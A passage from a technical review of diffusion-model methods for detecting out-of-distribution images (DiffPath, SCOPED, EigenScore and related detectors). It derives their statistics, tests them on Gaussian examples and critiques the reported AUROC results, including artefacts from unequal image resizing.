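An exact ImageNet path therefore cannot turn the CIFAR-10 distribution into Gaussian noise. The path turns the ImageNet distribution into Gaussian noise and preserves the KL divergence between the two datasets. The distribution of moved CIFAR-10 images is then as far from Gaussian noise, in KL divergence, as CIFAR-10 is from ImageNet, though a single moved image can still look like noise.

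A simpler argument justifies the detector without the theorem. The length of the noise prediction is a fixed function of the image, so it can serve as a detection statistic if its distribution differs between the two datasets. This argument doesn't require the network to approximate the score of either dataset. It also doesn't guarantee that the detector will work, because two very different datasets can have the same distribution of lengths.

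### Means a and −a

Heng and colleagues also give a Gaussian example, and it shows how the guarantee fails. Let a dataset have mean a and variance 1 in every direction, and let the diffusion process have f = −x and g² = 2. At time t the mean has shrunk to ae⁻ᵗ and the variance is still 1, so the score is −x + ae⁻ᵗ. The velocity is

−x − (−x + ae⁻ᵗ) = −ae⁻ᵗ.

Its derivative is ae⁻ᵗ, so both quantities have length ‖a‖e⁻ᵗ. The paper concludes that the statistics separate two such datasets better the farther apart their means are.

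That holds only if the means have different lengths. Datasets with means a and −a give identical norms, however far apart the means are. If every entry of a is 0.5 and d = 3,072, the means are 55 standard deviations apart, but a detector that uses only the norms performs at chance.

The example also differs from the detector in that each dataset has its own score. With a fixed base model of mean m and variance 1, solving the path equation gives

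ε = (x₀ − m) σ/√(1 + σ²),

where x₀ is the clean image. The noise prediction's length is then proportional to the distance between the image and the base dataset's mean, and so is the length of its derivative. Whether DiffPath-1D can tell two datasets apart depends on how far each lies from m, so changing the base dataset can make a pair easy or impossible.

Heng and colleagues found the same symmetry in real images. When pixel values lie between −1 and 1, flipping the sign of every value turns a picture into its photographic negative. DiffPath-1D had an AUROC of 0.500 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from their negatives.

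DiffPath-6D fixes this by keeping signs. It sums the first, second and third powers of the entries of ε over all pixels and steps, and does the same for ∂ε/∂t. The sums of second powers give the squared lengths. The sums of first and third powers change sign when the path does, so they can distinguish an image from its negative. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the six sums replaces the kernel density estimate, and the AUROC on the negatives rises to 0.994.

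In the Gaussian example, with m = 0, the sum of an image's entries is about 1,536 ± 55 for mean a and −1,536 ± 55 for mean −a, so the sums of first powers separate the two datasets perfectly. But the repair fails for some choices of a. If half the entries of a are 0.5 and half are −0.5, as in a checkerboard, then −a is the same checkerboard with its squares swapped. Sums over pixels ignore position, so all six statistics have the same distribution for both datasets, even though the means are still 55 standard deviations apart. A trained network does not treat pixels independently, so it may distinguish such patterns, but using the six sums does not guarantee that it will.

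### What the path measures for a Gaussian base

Base datasets with unequal widths show more of what the detector responds to. Let the base data have mean zero and standard deviation τ along some direction, and let an image lie z standard deviations from the mean along it. The path equation gives

ε = zσ/√(σ² + τ²), dε/dσ = zτ²/(σ² + τ²)^{3/2}.

Squaring either quantity and summing over the steps gives a weighted sum of z² over all directions, with weights that depend only on the widths τ and the choice of steps. If the weights were equal, the sum would be −2 log p(x) for the base distribution p, up to a constant. For Gaussian base data, DiffPath-1D therefore tests a reweighted log-likelihood under the base model against a normal range taken from the in-distribution images.

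Like MSMA, DiffPath flags values both above and below the normal range, so it can succeed where plain likelihood fails. Since that range comes from the in-distribution images, the diffusion model doesn't need to have been trained on them.

The derivative and the noise prediction differ only in their weights in the calculation, which gives no general reason to prefer the derivative, so the preference rests on experiments. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, a model trained on ImageNet separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.856 using the length of ε and 0.965 using the length of its derivative.

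### CelebA and ImageNet as base datasets

The main test uses twelve dataset pairs, with CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA as the in-distribution data. Each is paired with the other two and with CIFAR-100 and Textures, a collection of close-up photographs of surfaces, as OOD data. DiffPath-6D reached an average AUROC of 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.850 with a public ImageNet model at 64 × 64. With random weights, the average was 0.501.

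The last figure suggests that the detector needs a learned score and not just the architecture. This evidence may be weaker than it seems, because diffusion networks often start training with their last layer set to zero. Before training, such a network gives the same output for every image, so it can't do better than chance.

Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, list the results of both models for each pair.

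| In-distribution vs OOD | CelebA model | ImageNet model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.897 | 0.502 | +0.395 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 | +0.191 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 | +0.155 |
| CelebA vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.964 | +0.035 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 | +0.019 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.979 | 0.964 | +0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.923 | 0.841 | +0.082 |
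| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.910 | 0.856 | +0.054 |
| SVHN vs Textures | 0.981 | 0.969 | +0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.580 | +0.010 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.953 | 0.954 | −0.001 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.943 | −0.004 |

Six of the twelve pairs contain CelebA, and they account for 84% of the CelebA model's total gain. The average rises from 0.844 to 0.979 on those six pairs and from 0.857 to 0.883 on the other six. Because the model was trained on CelebA, only the other six pairs test it on two unfamiliar datasets, so their average of 0.883 better indicates how DiffPath performs on data outside its model's training set. The models being compared also differ in resolution as well as base dataset, so even the small gain on these pairs may not come from training on faces.

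The ImageNet model scores 0.502 when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset and CelebA is out-of-distribution, and 0.807 when they are swapped. It computes the same six numbers for an image in both cases, so the difference must come from the density model. The statistics of faces probably fall within the wide range that CIFAR-10 covers, so they look normal, while many CIFAR-10 images fall outside the narrower range of faces. A more accurate score network wouldn't necessarily help, because the density model can only flag values that are rare in the in-distribution data.

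Abdi and colleagues list an average of 0.945 for MSMA on the same pairs, but MSMA trains a separate network for each in-distribution dataset. DiffPath avoids that training and is slightly less accurate.

### Unequal resizing

The ImageNet model takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are 32 × 32 and have to be enlarged, while CelebA and Textures photographs are larger and have to be shrunk. An enlarged image has no real detail at the finest scale. Interpolation computes its 12,288 colour values from 3,072, so all enlarged images lie in a 3,072-dimensional subspace, unlike the shrunk photographs.

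This makes some pairs easy to separate for reasons unrelated to their content. Suppose the base data were Gaussian and an image that had not been enlarged deviated by a typical amount in all 12,288 directions. Its sum of z² would be 12,288 ± 157. An enlarged image that varied in only 3,072 of those directions would have a sum of about 3,072 ± 78, so almost any statistic could separate the two.

To remove the difference, Heng and colleagues shrank every dataset to 32 × 32 and then enlarged them all to 64 × 64. The ImageNet model's average of 0.850 comes from this procedure. Without the first step, its average was 0.942. Equalizing the resizing lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.999 to 0.502, which is about chance, so the detector can't distinguish animals and vehicles from faces when all the images are resized the same way.

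The first version of the paper resized every dataset directly to 64 × 64, and its results show where the advantage came from. The table averages the ImageNet model's published AUROCs over two groups of pairs. The unequal column uses the run that averaged 0.943 overall, with 100 network evaluations per image.

| Dataset pairs | Unequal resizing | Equal resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pairs of a 32 × 32 dataset and a larger one | 0.999 | 0.844 |
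| Five pairs with both datasets small or both large | 0.864 | 0.859 |

Equal resizing removed almost nothing from the pairs that had nothing to hide. On the other seven, the detector lost 0.155.

The artefact also seems to have reversed a conclusion about the base dataset. The May 2024 version compared four base datasets using DiffPath-1D. ImageNet had the highest average, 0.936, against 0.794 for SVHN, 0.780 for CelebA and 0.739 for CIFAR-10. Heng and colleagues concluded that the base dataset must be large and diverse. If the three smaller models worked at 32 × 32, as the CelebA model of the final version does, only the ImageNet model could use the missing detail in enlarged images. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the CelebA model scored 0.55 and the ImageNet model scored 0.998.

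The same version includes a check on resizing that didn't reveal the problem. It compared several interpolation methods and found average AUROCs of about 0.9 or higher with all of them, with bilinear interpolation the best. Each test applied one method to all the datasets, so the small images were still enlarged and the large ones still shrunk. The comparison tested whether the detector depended on a particular interpolation method, but the problem came from the direction of the resizing.

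Resizing all images to the same final size may not remove every trace of earlier processing. The CIFAR-10 photographs were already shrunk when the dataset was made, probably with a different procedure from the one applied to CelebA. Some of the 0.897 that the CelebA model gets on this pair could come from such differences. Equal resizing removes the largest of them, but the paper's theory does not predict how much the result depends on it.

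### Near-OOD tests

DiffPath performs close to chance at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, scoring 0.590 with the CelebA model. Heng and colleagues also ran the ImageNet model on two near-OOD tasks from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, and compared it with four detectors that use a classifier's features or outputs.

DiffPath-6D averaged 0.607 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The classifier-based methods scored between 0.783 and 0.907, and the best of them measured distances to the nearest neighbours among the classifier's features. Heng and colleagues suggest that training on class labels forces a network to learn the fine distinctions these pairs require, while generative training does not emphasize them.

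For TinyImageNet against SSB and NINCO, two sets of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual list, DiffPath-6D scored 0.845 and the best classifier-based method scored 0.818. But TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so here the diffusion model had trained on the in-distribution data. TinyImageNet images are also 64 × 64 pixels, while the OOD photographs need shrinking, so differences in resizing may again have helped DiffPath-6D.

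### Later versions of the idea

In DiffPathV2, Abdi and colleagues replace the noise prediction in the statistic with its squared error against the true noise, then give more weight to regions where the summed noise predictions differ in structure from the image. They report an average of 0.949 with CelebA as the base dataset and 0.760 with ImageNet. Their tests use equal resizing, so the results support the finding that a more diverse base dataset isn't always better.

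The rest of the result is hard to interpret because the paper defines the error using ordinary random noising, but its algorithm calls for the deterministic path. That path adds no noise, so there is no true noise to compare with.

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DiffPathV2 scores 0.994 with the CelebA model and 0.001 with the ImageNet model. Both models separate the datasets almost perfectly, but the ImageNet model ranks them in the wrong order. Without the structural weighting, the CelebA model scores 0.527. A measure of local structure seems unlikely to separate two datasets with such similar content, and a difference in how the code scales or processes the files would be a more ordinary explanation. The improvement over DiffPath depends on this one pair. Without it, DiffPathV2 averages 0.942 and DiffPath averages 0.962.

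*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of reference images. Its detector, UFCOD, uses two of DiffPath's six quantities, the squared length of the noise predictions and the squared length of their step-to-step changes. It measures a soft minimum distance from the test image's two numbers to those of about 100 in-distribution images. With a CelebA model at 32 × 32, UFCOD averaged 0.937 over the same twelve pairs, slightly above DiffPath's 0.931. With only two numbers per image, a hundred examples can cover the normal range reasonably well. Choosing the examples at random instead of for coverage lowered the average over the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests by only 0.01.

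UFCOD's theory has the same gap as DiffPath's. Under the theory, OOD images have higher energy when the model has trained on the in-distribution data, but the CelebA model has not trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. As described, UFCOD also draws fresh noise at every level, so the change between two steps mostly reflects the two random draws and may add little to the first quantity. Some of the reported numbers need checking. The main table gives 0.547 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but the discussion of a later figure gives 0.774 for the same pair.

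Heng and colleagues warn that a single diffusion model trained on natural photographs may not work for specialized uses such as medical images. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) compared DiffPath-6D with its own detector on scientific datasets. No ready-made diffusion model existed for these datasets, so the paper had to train one on the in-distribution data of each. DiffPath-6D had marginally higher AUROCs than the paper's detector, but it was designed to avoid training a new model for each dataset.

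## Detectors that use the derivative of the score: SCOPED and EigenScore

DiffPath records how the noise prediction changes along one path from image to noise. The score Jacobian ∇s describes how the score changes when the image moves slightly in any direction. Because the score is the gradient of the log-density, the Jacobian gives the log-density's curvature at that image.

Two detectors published in October 2025 use the Jacobian of the score, which describes the curvature of the log-density. SCOPED compares the trace of the Jacobian with the squared length of the score. EigenScore measures how much variation there is among the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image, which the Jacobian determines.

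### The score-curvature identity

Hyvärinen's integration by parts works for the true score as well as for a model's. Since p(x)sᵢ(x) = ∂ᵢp(x),

∫ p(x) sᵢ(x)² dx = ∫ sᵢ(x) ∂ᵢp(x) dx = −∫ p(x) ∂ᵢsᵢ(x) dx,

provided that p(x)sᵢ(x) dies away at infinity. Adding up the coordinates gives

E‖s(x)‖² = −E[ tr ∇s(x) ].

The trace adds up the curvature of the log-density along all the axes, and it is negative where the log-density curves downwards. Over the whole distribution, then, the average squared slope equals the average downward curvature. SCOPED takes the ratio of the two at a single input:

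T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / ( −tr ∇s(x) ).

For an isotropic Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the score is −x/τ² and each of the d diagonal entries of the Jacobian is −1/τ², so

T(x) = ‖x‖²/(dτ²).

With d = 3,072, samples have T = 1 ± 0.026. The origin has T = 0, and data with twice the standard deviation have T of about 4. In this example, T is near 1 only in the shell that holds the typical set, and *SCOPED* proposes that values near 1 indicate typicality for high-dimensional distributions generally.

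The identity alone doesn't justify that step, because it holds on average, not for each point. The two-variance Gaussian from the discussion of MSMA has variances 1 and 0.01, so −tr ∇s = 1 + 100 = 101 everywhere. Outlier A, five standard deviations out along the wide axis, has ‖s‖² = 25 and T = 0.25. Outlier B, five standard deviations out along the narrow axis, has ‖s‖² = 2,500 and T = 24.8. B is far above T's expected value of 1, but more than a third of in-distribution points have a lower T than A, so the ratio misses A. The wide axis contributes only 1/101 of the expected value, so an input would have to lie ten standard deviations out along it to raise T by about 1.

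For any Gaussian, the curvature is the same at every point, so T is the squared score norm divided by a constant and ranks inputs as the norm does. T also needs several noise levels, for the same reason as the norm. SCOPED adds noise to the input and computes T for the blurred density. At σ = 1, T averages 5.0 for A and 0.99 for B, so it now detects A and misses B.

T differs from the norm only when the curvature varies between inputs, as it probably does for images. Suppose the data near an image lie on a k-dimensional surface. When the noise is weak, ‖s‖² and −tr ∇s are both about (d − k)/σ², so T is about 1 for any k. The ratio thus cancels the effect of k on the score norm, which is useful when the in-distribution images range from simple to complex. But if SVHN images have fewer degrees of freedom than CIFAR-10 images, and the network generalizes to SVHN, the ratio discards a difference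 that a detector could have used.

### Hutchinson's trace estimator

To avoid computing the trace one pixel value at a time, SCOPED uses Hutchinson's estimator, which needs only a random direction. Draw a vector v whose entries have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. For any square matrix M,

E[ vᵀMv ] = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ E[vᵢvⱼ] = Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ = tr M,

since E[vᵢvⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Sliced score matching relies on the same fact.

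The product (∇s)v is the rate at which the score changes as the input moves along v. Automatic differentiation computes this Jacobian-vector product without forming the matrix, with about as much computation as one more forward pass. The dot product of the result with v is an estimate of the trace.

The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and the noise depends on the distribution of v. If the Jacobian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and v has Gaussian entries, a single draw has a relative error of about √(2/d), or 2.6% for d = 3,072. That is as large as the natural variation of T around 1 in the isotropic Gaussian. If the entries of v are instead +1 or −1, only the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian contribute error. *SCOPED* states that one draw is often sufficient and that averaging a few reduces the variance.

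### Calibration, noise levels and the sign factor

The raw values of T aren't comparable across datasets, models and noise levels, so SCOPED doesn't use a fixed threshold around 1. Instead, it computes T for in-distribution data, fits a kernel density estimate h to the values, and uses −log h(T(x)) as the detection statistic. The detector can then flag inputs whose ratio T is too low or too high.

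This calibration matters more than the identity in the image experiments, because they use the CelebA model that Heng and colleagues used for DiffPath. The identity describes data that follow the model's own distribution, so it predicts an average ratio near 1 only for noisy faces. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the identity doesn't determine the usual value of T, so the method relies on the kernel density estimate to capture it.

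To choose noise levels for images, SCOPED plots the share of the total energy that comes from the image rather than the noise. It uses step 1 of the diffusion process, which preserves fine detail, and step 300, where by this measure about 95% of the signal remains and the curve begins a roughly linear decline. The detector evaluates T at both steps and keeps the larger of the two detection statistics. Unlike the tuning of many earlier detectors, this procedure needs no OOD data. However, the curve comes from CIFAR-10, while some of the tests use SVHN or CelebA as the in-distribution data.

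Finally, SCOPED multiplies T by the sign of Σᵢ sᵢ(x), the sum of the score's entries. This step is odd because the ratio already has a definite sign. That sign comes from the trace and depends on whether the log-density curves downwards or upwards overall, so reversing the score's direction at a point would not change it. The stated reason for the step is that the ratio's sign would otherwise be ambiguous, because squaring the numerator discards the score's orientation while the trace keeps its sign.

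The sign factor adds information rather than correcting what was already there. By Tweedie's formula, Σᵢ sᵢ is positive when the denoiser makes the image brighter overall and negative when it makes it darker. DiffPath-6D includes similar information through its sums of first powers. This information may well help a detector, but the argument from typicality doesn't justify including it.

### Results on control tasks

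SCOPED's first tests come from reinforcement learning, where a program called a policy learns to control a simulated robot by trial and error. Each data point is one transition: the robot's state, the action, the next state and the reward. The developers trained a diffusion model on one policy's transitions and tested whether SCOPED could distinguish them from another policy's transitions. The test used a single noise level, the one most likely to be drawn during training.

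On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots, SCOPED had an AUROC of 1.000 in all ten tests. Four of the tests compared policies trained on the same task with different random seeds. Others compared tasks with the same robot but different rewards, such as a humanoid that has to stand and one that has to walk. When the model was trained on one humanoid task, T stayed close to 1 on that task's transitions and was higher and more spread out on the other's.

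These results show that the statistic responds to small differences, but the tests may be easy. The policies chose actions deterministically, which keeps each one close to its usual movements. The SCOPED paper presents the tests as sanity checks and doesn't compare SCOPED with any other detector, so a nearest-neighbour search might have done as well. Someone monitoring a robot might also consider a second policy normal if it does the same job.

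D4RL, a public set of recorded robot data, was harder. It includes data from untrained, partly trained and fully trained policies, as well as a mixture recorded during training. SCOPED separated most pairs almost perfectly for two of the robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker. It did worse on the four-legged ant, especially at telling partly trained from fully trained policies.

Models trained on the mixture, the most diverse training set, gave the weakest detectors for the hopper and the walker. *SCOPED* suggests that the mixture overlaps with the other datasets, while an expert policy covers a broad but coherent region. More diverse training data also failed to help in DiffPath, where the CelebA model outperformed the ImageNet model.

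### Results on images

The image tests cover nine pairs of datasets, with images resized equally, as in DiffPath's final version. The table gives AUROCs for the standard detector with steps 1 and 300, the same detector without the sign factor, and step 300 alone. The last column shows the AUROC for the best single step for each pair, chosen after seeing the results, which no real user could do.

| In-distribution vs OOD | Two steps | Two steps, no sign factor | Step 300 | Best single step |
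|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.774 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.477 | 0.863 | 0.460 | 0.768 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.959 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.602 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
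| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.994 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.962 | 0.634 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Average | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.944 |

On the same nine pairs, DiffPath averages 0.918 and MSMA 0.928, so SCOPED is somewhat less accurate than both, but it needs less computation. The standard version uses two forward passes and two Jacobian-vector products, equivalent to about four forward passes, and all of them can run in parallel. DiffPath and MSMA need ten forward passes each, and DiffPath has to run its passes one after another. SCOPED therefore needs about 2.5 times less computation than these two, a smaller reduction than the order of magnitude that *SCOPED* claims over earlier methods in general. The reduction is much larger relative to reconstruction detectors, which need hundreds or thousands of passes.

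The rows with CelebA as the in-distribution data are the proper test of the typicality argument, because only in those rows was the model trained on the in-distribution dataset. Without the sign factor, SCOPED's AUROC is 0.602 against CIFAR-10 and 0.634 against CIFAR-100, so most of the separation on these two pairs comes from the sign of a sum, not from the ratio. If every face had the same sign and the ratio kept its AUROC of 0.602, about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 images would need the opposite sign to raise the AUROC to 0.925. The paper does not investigate why the sign differs so consistently.

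On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the sign factor has the opposite effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.863 to below chance. A near-OOD result of 0.863 from a model trained on faces would be remarkable, but it isn't stable. With steps 1 and 200 instead of 1 and 300, the detector scores 0.408 without the sign factor and 0.812 with it. If the detector were measuring a real difference in content between the two datasets, its score should not depend this much on the choice of steps and the sign factor. DiffPathV2's results on the same pair raised a similar doubt, and both detectors need an independent check.

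Other pairs also depend heavily on the noise level. With a single step, CIFAR-10 against CelebA rises from 0.280 at step 200 to 0.867 at step 300. Averaged over the nine pairs, single-step results range from 0.750 to 0.884, and the developers' choice of step 300 happens to be the best of the ten steps they tried. Using the best step for each pair raises the average to 0.944, which shows how much a reliable rule for choosing the level could gain, although taking the maximum of ten noisy results inflates this figure. The sign factor raises the average over 25 pairs of steps from 0.810 to 0.842. This comparison used the OOD test sets, so the evidence for keeping the factor comes partly from OOD data.

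### The covariance of the clean image

EigenScore starts from the denoiser's output, D(x̃, σ) = E[x | x̃], which is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x̃. The posterior covariance describes how these images spread around their average, and the score Jacobian gives it exactly.

To see why, write the average as an integral over clean images with weights p(x)g(x̃ | x)/p(x̃; σ). Differentiating a weight with respect to x̃ multiplies it by the difference between two gradients, ∇ log g(x̃ | x) and s(x̃, σ). Both are known:

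(x − x̃)/σ² − ( D(x̃, σ) − x̃ )/σ² = ( x − D(x̃, σ) )/σ².

The derivative of the average is therefore

∇D(x̃, σ) = E[ x (x − D(x̃, σ))ᵀ | x̃ ]/σ² = Cov(x | x̃)/σ².

Since D(x̃, σ) = x̃ + σ²s(x̃, σ), its derivative is also I + σ²∇s(x̃, σ), where I is the identity matrix. Putting the two together gives

Cov(x | x̃) = σ²( I + σ²∇s(x̃, σ) ).

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in which the clean image remains uncertain, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. For a blurred face, moving the image along a leading eigenvector might open or close the mouth. The trace is the total variance, and its average over noisy in-distribution data is the denoiser's mean squared error.

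### Why the leading eigenvalues might grow

Shoushtari and colleagues expect a denoiser trained on in-distribution data to make larger errors on OOD inputs, and so to have a larger posterior covariance there. Their KL identity does not establish that the errors are larger, as the example of smoother OOD inputs showed. Larger errors also would not imply a larger covariance, because the average error equals the trace of the covariance only when the clean images come from the in-distribution data. For OOD images, the denoiser can be badly wrong while its covariance is small.

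A Gaussian shows this most clearly. If the data have standard deviation τ along some direction, the posterior variance along it is

σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²),

which doesn't depend on the input. An outlier a thousand standard deviations away has exactly the same posterior covariance as a typical sample, so an exact version of EigenScore would perform at chance for any OOD data. The score norm, by contrast, would be a thousand times larger than usual along that direction.

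The covariance varies only when the data are not Gaussian. Suppose the in-distribution images form two tight clusters a distance D apart, and the noisy input came from one with probability w and from the other with probability 1 − w. The variance along the line between them is w(1 − w)D². For clusters 5.5 apart (0.1 per colour value), the leading eigenvalue is about 7.6 halfway between them and nearly zero close to either one. Far beyond either cluster on the same line, w is close to 0 or 1, so the eigenvalue is again nearly zero.

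So the leading eigenvalues should grow for OOD inputs that resemble several kinds of in-distribution image at once. This may describe near-OOD tests quite well, since a noisy picture of a tractor from CIFAR-100 could be compatible with both a car and a truck from CIFAR-10. House numbers are a harder case because a denoiser has little uncertainty about a plain background.

Shoushtari and colleagues illustrate the growth with CelebA faces, on which a denoiser trained on CIFAR-100 gives blurrier outputs and larger leading eigenvalues than one trained on CelebA. Like the KL identity, this compares two denoisers on the same images. Their histogram of eigenvalue sums for a single CIFAR-10 model is better evidence. It shows that CIFAR-100 and SVHN images both tend to have larger sums than CIFAR-10 images.

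### Computing the eigenvalues

The posterior covariance of a 32 × 32 colour image has more than nine million entries, but finding its largest eigenvalues doesn't require writing it down. Multiplying a vector by a symmetric matrix stretches it most along the leading eigenvector, so repeated multiplication turns almost any starting vector towards that direction. EigenScore approximates each product with two runs of the denoiser:

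∇D(x̃, σ) v ≈ ( D(x̃ + cv, σ) − D(x̃ − cv, σ) )/(2c), for a small number c.

To find several eigenvectors, the method repeats this for several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular to one another after each round, since they would otherwise all converge to the first eigenvector. Once a unit vector v has converged, multiplying the length of the product by σ² gives its eigenvalue. The method uses only forward passes and needs no differentiation.

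The detector adds up the leading eigenvalues at each noise level, repeats this for several draws of noise, standardizes the results using in-distribution training images, and sums them. A large sum marks an OOD input. With five noise levels, 20 draws and three eigenvalues, each round of multiplication takes 600 forward passes per image. Using five draws instead of 20 lowers the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832.

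Keeping only the leading eigenvalues helps a great deal. The denoising error alone averages 0.652 with the same noise levels and number of draws. To explain why, Shoushtari and colleagues mistakenly state that all eigenvalues approach σ² when the noise is very wide, so that the small ones contain only noise. In fact, as σ grows, the noisy image contains less information about the clean one, and the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the whole dataset. In the Gaussian formula with τ = 1 and σ = 10, the posterior variance is 0.99, whereas their claim would give about 100. They prove that the score Jacobian is at most a constant divided by σ², but then treat σ² times the Jacobian as if it vanished, when it can stay constant.

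The correct limit still explains why wide noise is unhelpful. If the posterior covariance approaches the dataset's covariance for every input, it can't distinguish one input from another. In the experiments, the largest eigenvalue lost accuracy slowly as the noise grew, and the second and third lost it faster. Using a single eigenvalue was slightly better on average (0.840) than summing three (0.834).

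### EigenScore's results

Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels separately for each pair of datasets, using a validation set of 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD images. They therefore tuned the detector on examples of the OOD data, which is not allowed when the task is defined as unsupervised. They also ran the detector with the same five noise levels for every pair, and these results are a better guide to its performance. DDPM-OOD, the reconstruction detector of Graham and colleagues, was the strongest competitor on average.

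| In-distribution vs OOD | EigenScore, tuned per pair | EigenScore, same settings | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.462 |
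| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.496 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.870 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.963 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.817 |

Without tuning, the lead over DDPM-OOD shrinks from 0.052 to 0.017. The remaining lead depends on the choice of noise levels, because using ten instead of five lowers the detector's average to 0.808. Each test used only 500 images per dataset, so a single AUROC near 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.013.

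Compared with DDPM-OOD, the detector does worst on the three pairs whose OOD images come from SVHN. This fits the expectation that a denoiser is fairly certain about smooth images. DDPM-OOD benefits from LPIPS features, which also accounted for its success on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the original tests.

EigenScore's most interesting result is its AUROC of 0.869, even with fixed settings, when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100. Most of the diffusion-based detectors above score around 0.6 on this pair. Unequal resizing cannot explain the gap, because both datasets have the same native resolution. When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.635, presumably because the hundred training classes are varied enough that the network's uncertainty is no higher on CIFAR-10 images than on CIFAR-100 images.

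The near-OOD tests also include TinyImageNet, where the tuned detector scores 0.973 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and 0.888 with CIFAR-100. DiffPath scores higher, with 0.993 and 0.995, but reaches only 0.554 and 0.475 on the two CIFAR pairs. TinyImageNet images have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, while CIFAR images are already that size, and DiffPath has already proved sensitive to unequal resizing. Its TinyImageNet scores probably reflect the resizing, and some of EigenScore's may too.

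Several baselines also did much worse here than in earlier tests. On SVHN against CelebA, DiffPath scored 0.328, compared with the 0.979 reported by Heng and colleagues. Plain likelihood from a diffusion model scored 0.635 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where Heng and colleagues reported 0.990. Shoushtari and colleagues trained their own diffusion models, which may explain some of the differences, but the detectors' rankings are uncertain when results for the same method can vary this much.

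Shoushtari and colleagues object that likelihoods respond more to low-level image statistics than to content. They also show that the norms of the score and of its time derivative overlap almost completely on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which is a real weakness. The reversed order of the norms on SVHN matters less, because MSMA, DiffPath and SCOPED can all flag unusually small values. EigenScore flags only unusually large values, and its order can also reverse. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA with fixed settings, its AUROC was 0.448, so faces tended to have slightly smaller eigenvalue sums than in-distribution images.

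### The change in log-density with the noise level

SCOPED divides the squared length of the score by the trace of its Jacobian. Adding them instead gives a quantity with a direct meaning. The heat equation has already given the rate at which the log-density changes with σ², in the discussion of noise-level estimation. Multiplying that rate by 2σ², the derivative of σ² with respect to log σ, gives

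∂ log p(x; σ)/∂ log σ = σ²( tr ∇s(x, σ) + ‖s(x, σ)‖² ).

The sum is the rate at which the log-density at a fixed point changes with the logarithm of the noise level. The exact noise-level estimator of Livernoche and colleagues searches for a level where this rate is zero, which is where SCOPED's ratio T equals 1.

The same rate reveals how many dimensions the data have near x. Suppose that x lies on a surface with k dimensions inside a d-dimensional space. Gaussian noise of width σ reaches an amount of data proportional to σᵏ and spreads it over a volume proportional to σᵈ. The blurred density is therefore proportional to σᵏ⁻ᵈ, and its logarithm changes at the rate k − d. Solving for k gives

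k ≈ d + σ²( tr ∇s(x, σ) + ‖s(x, σ)‖² ),

when σ is small. This number is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of ways in which a data point can vary without leaving the surface. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced this formula as an estimator called FLIPD, which works with any common diffusion model and uses Hutchinson's method for the trace.

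The posterior covariance and Tweedie's formula turn the estimate into

k ≈ ( tr Cov(x_clean | x) + ‖D(x, σ) − x‖² )/σ²,

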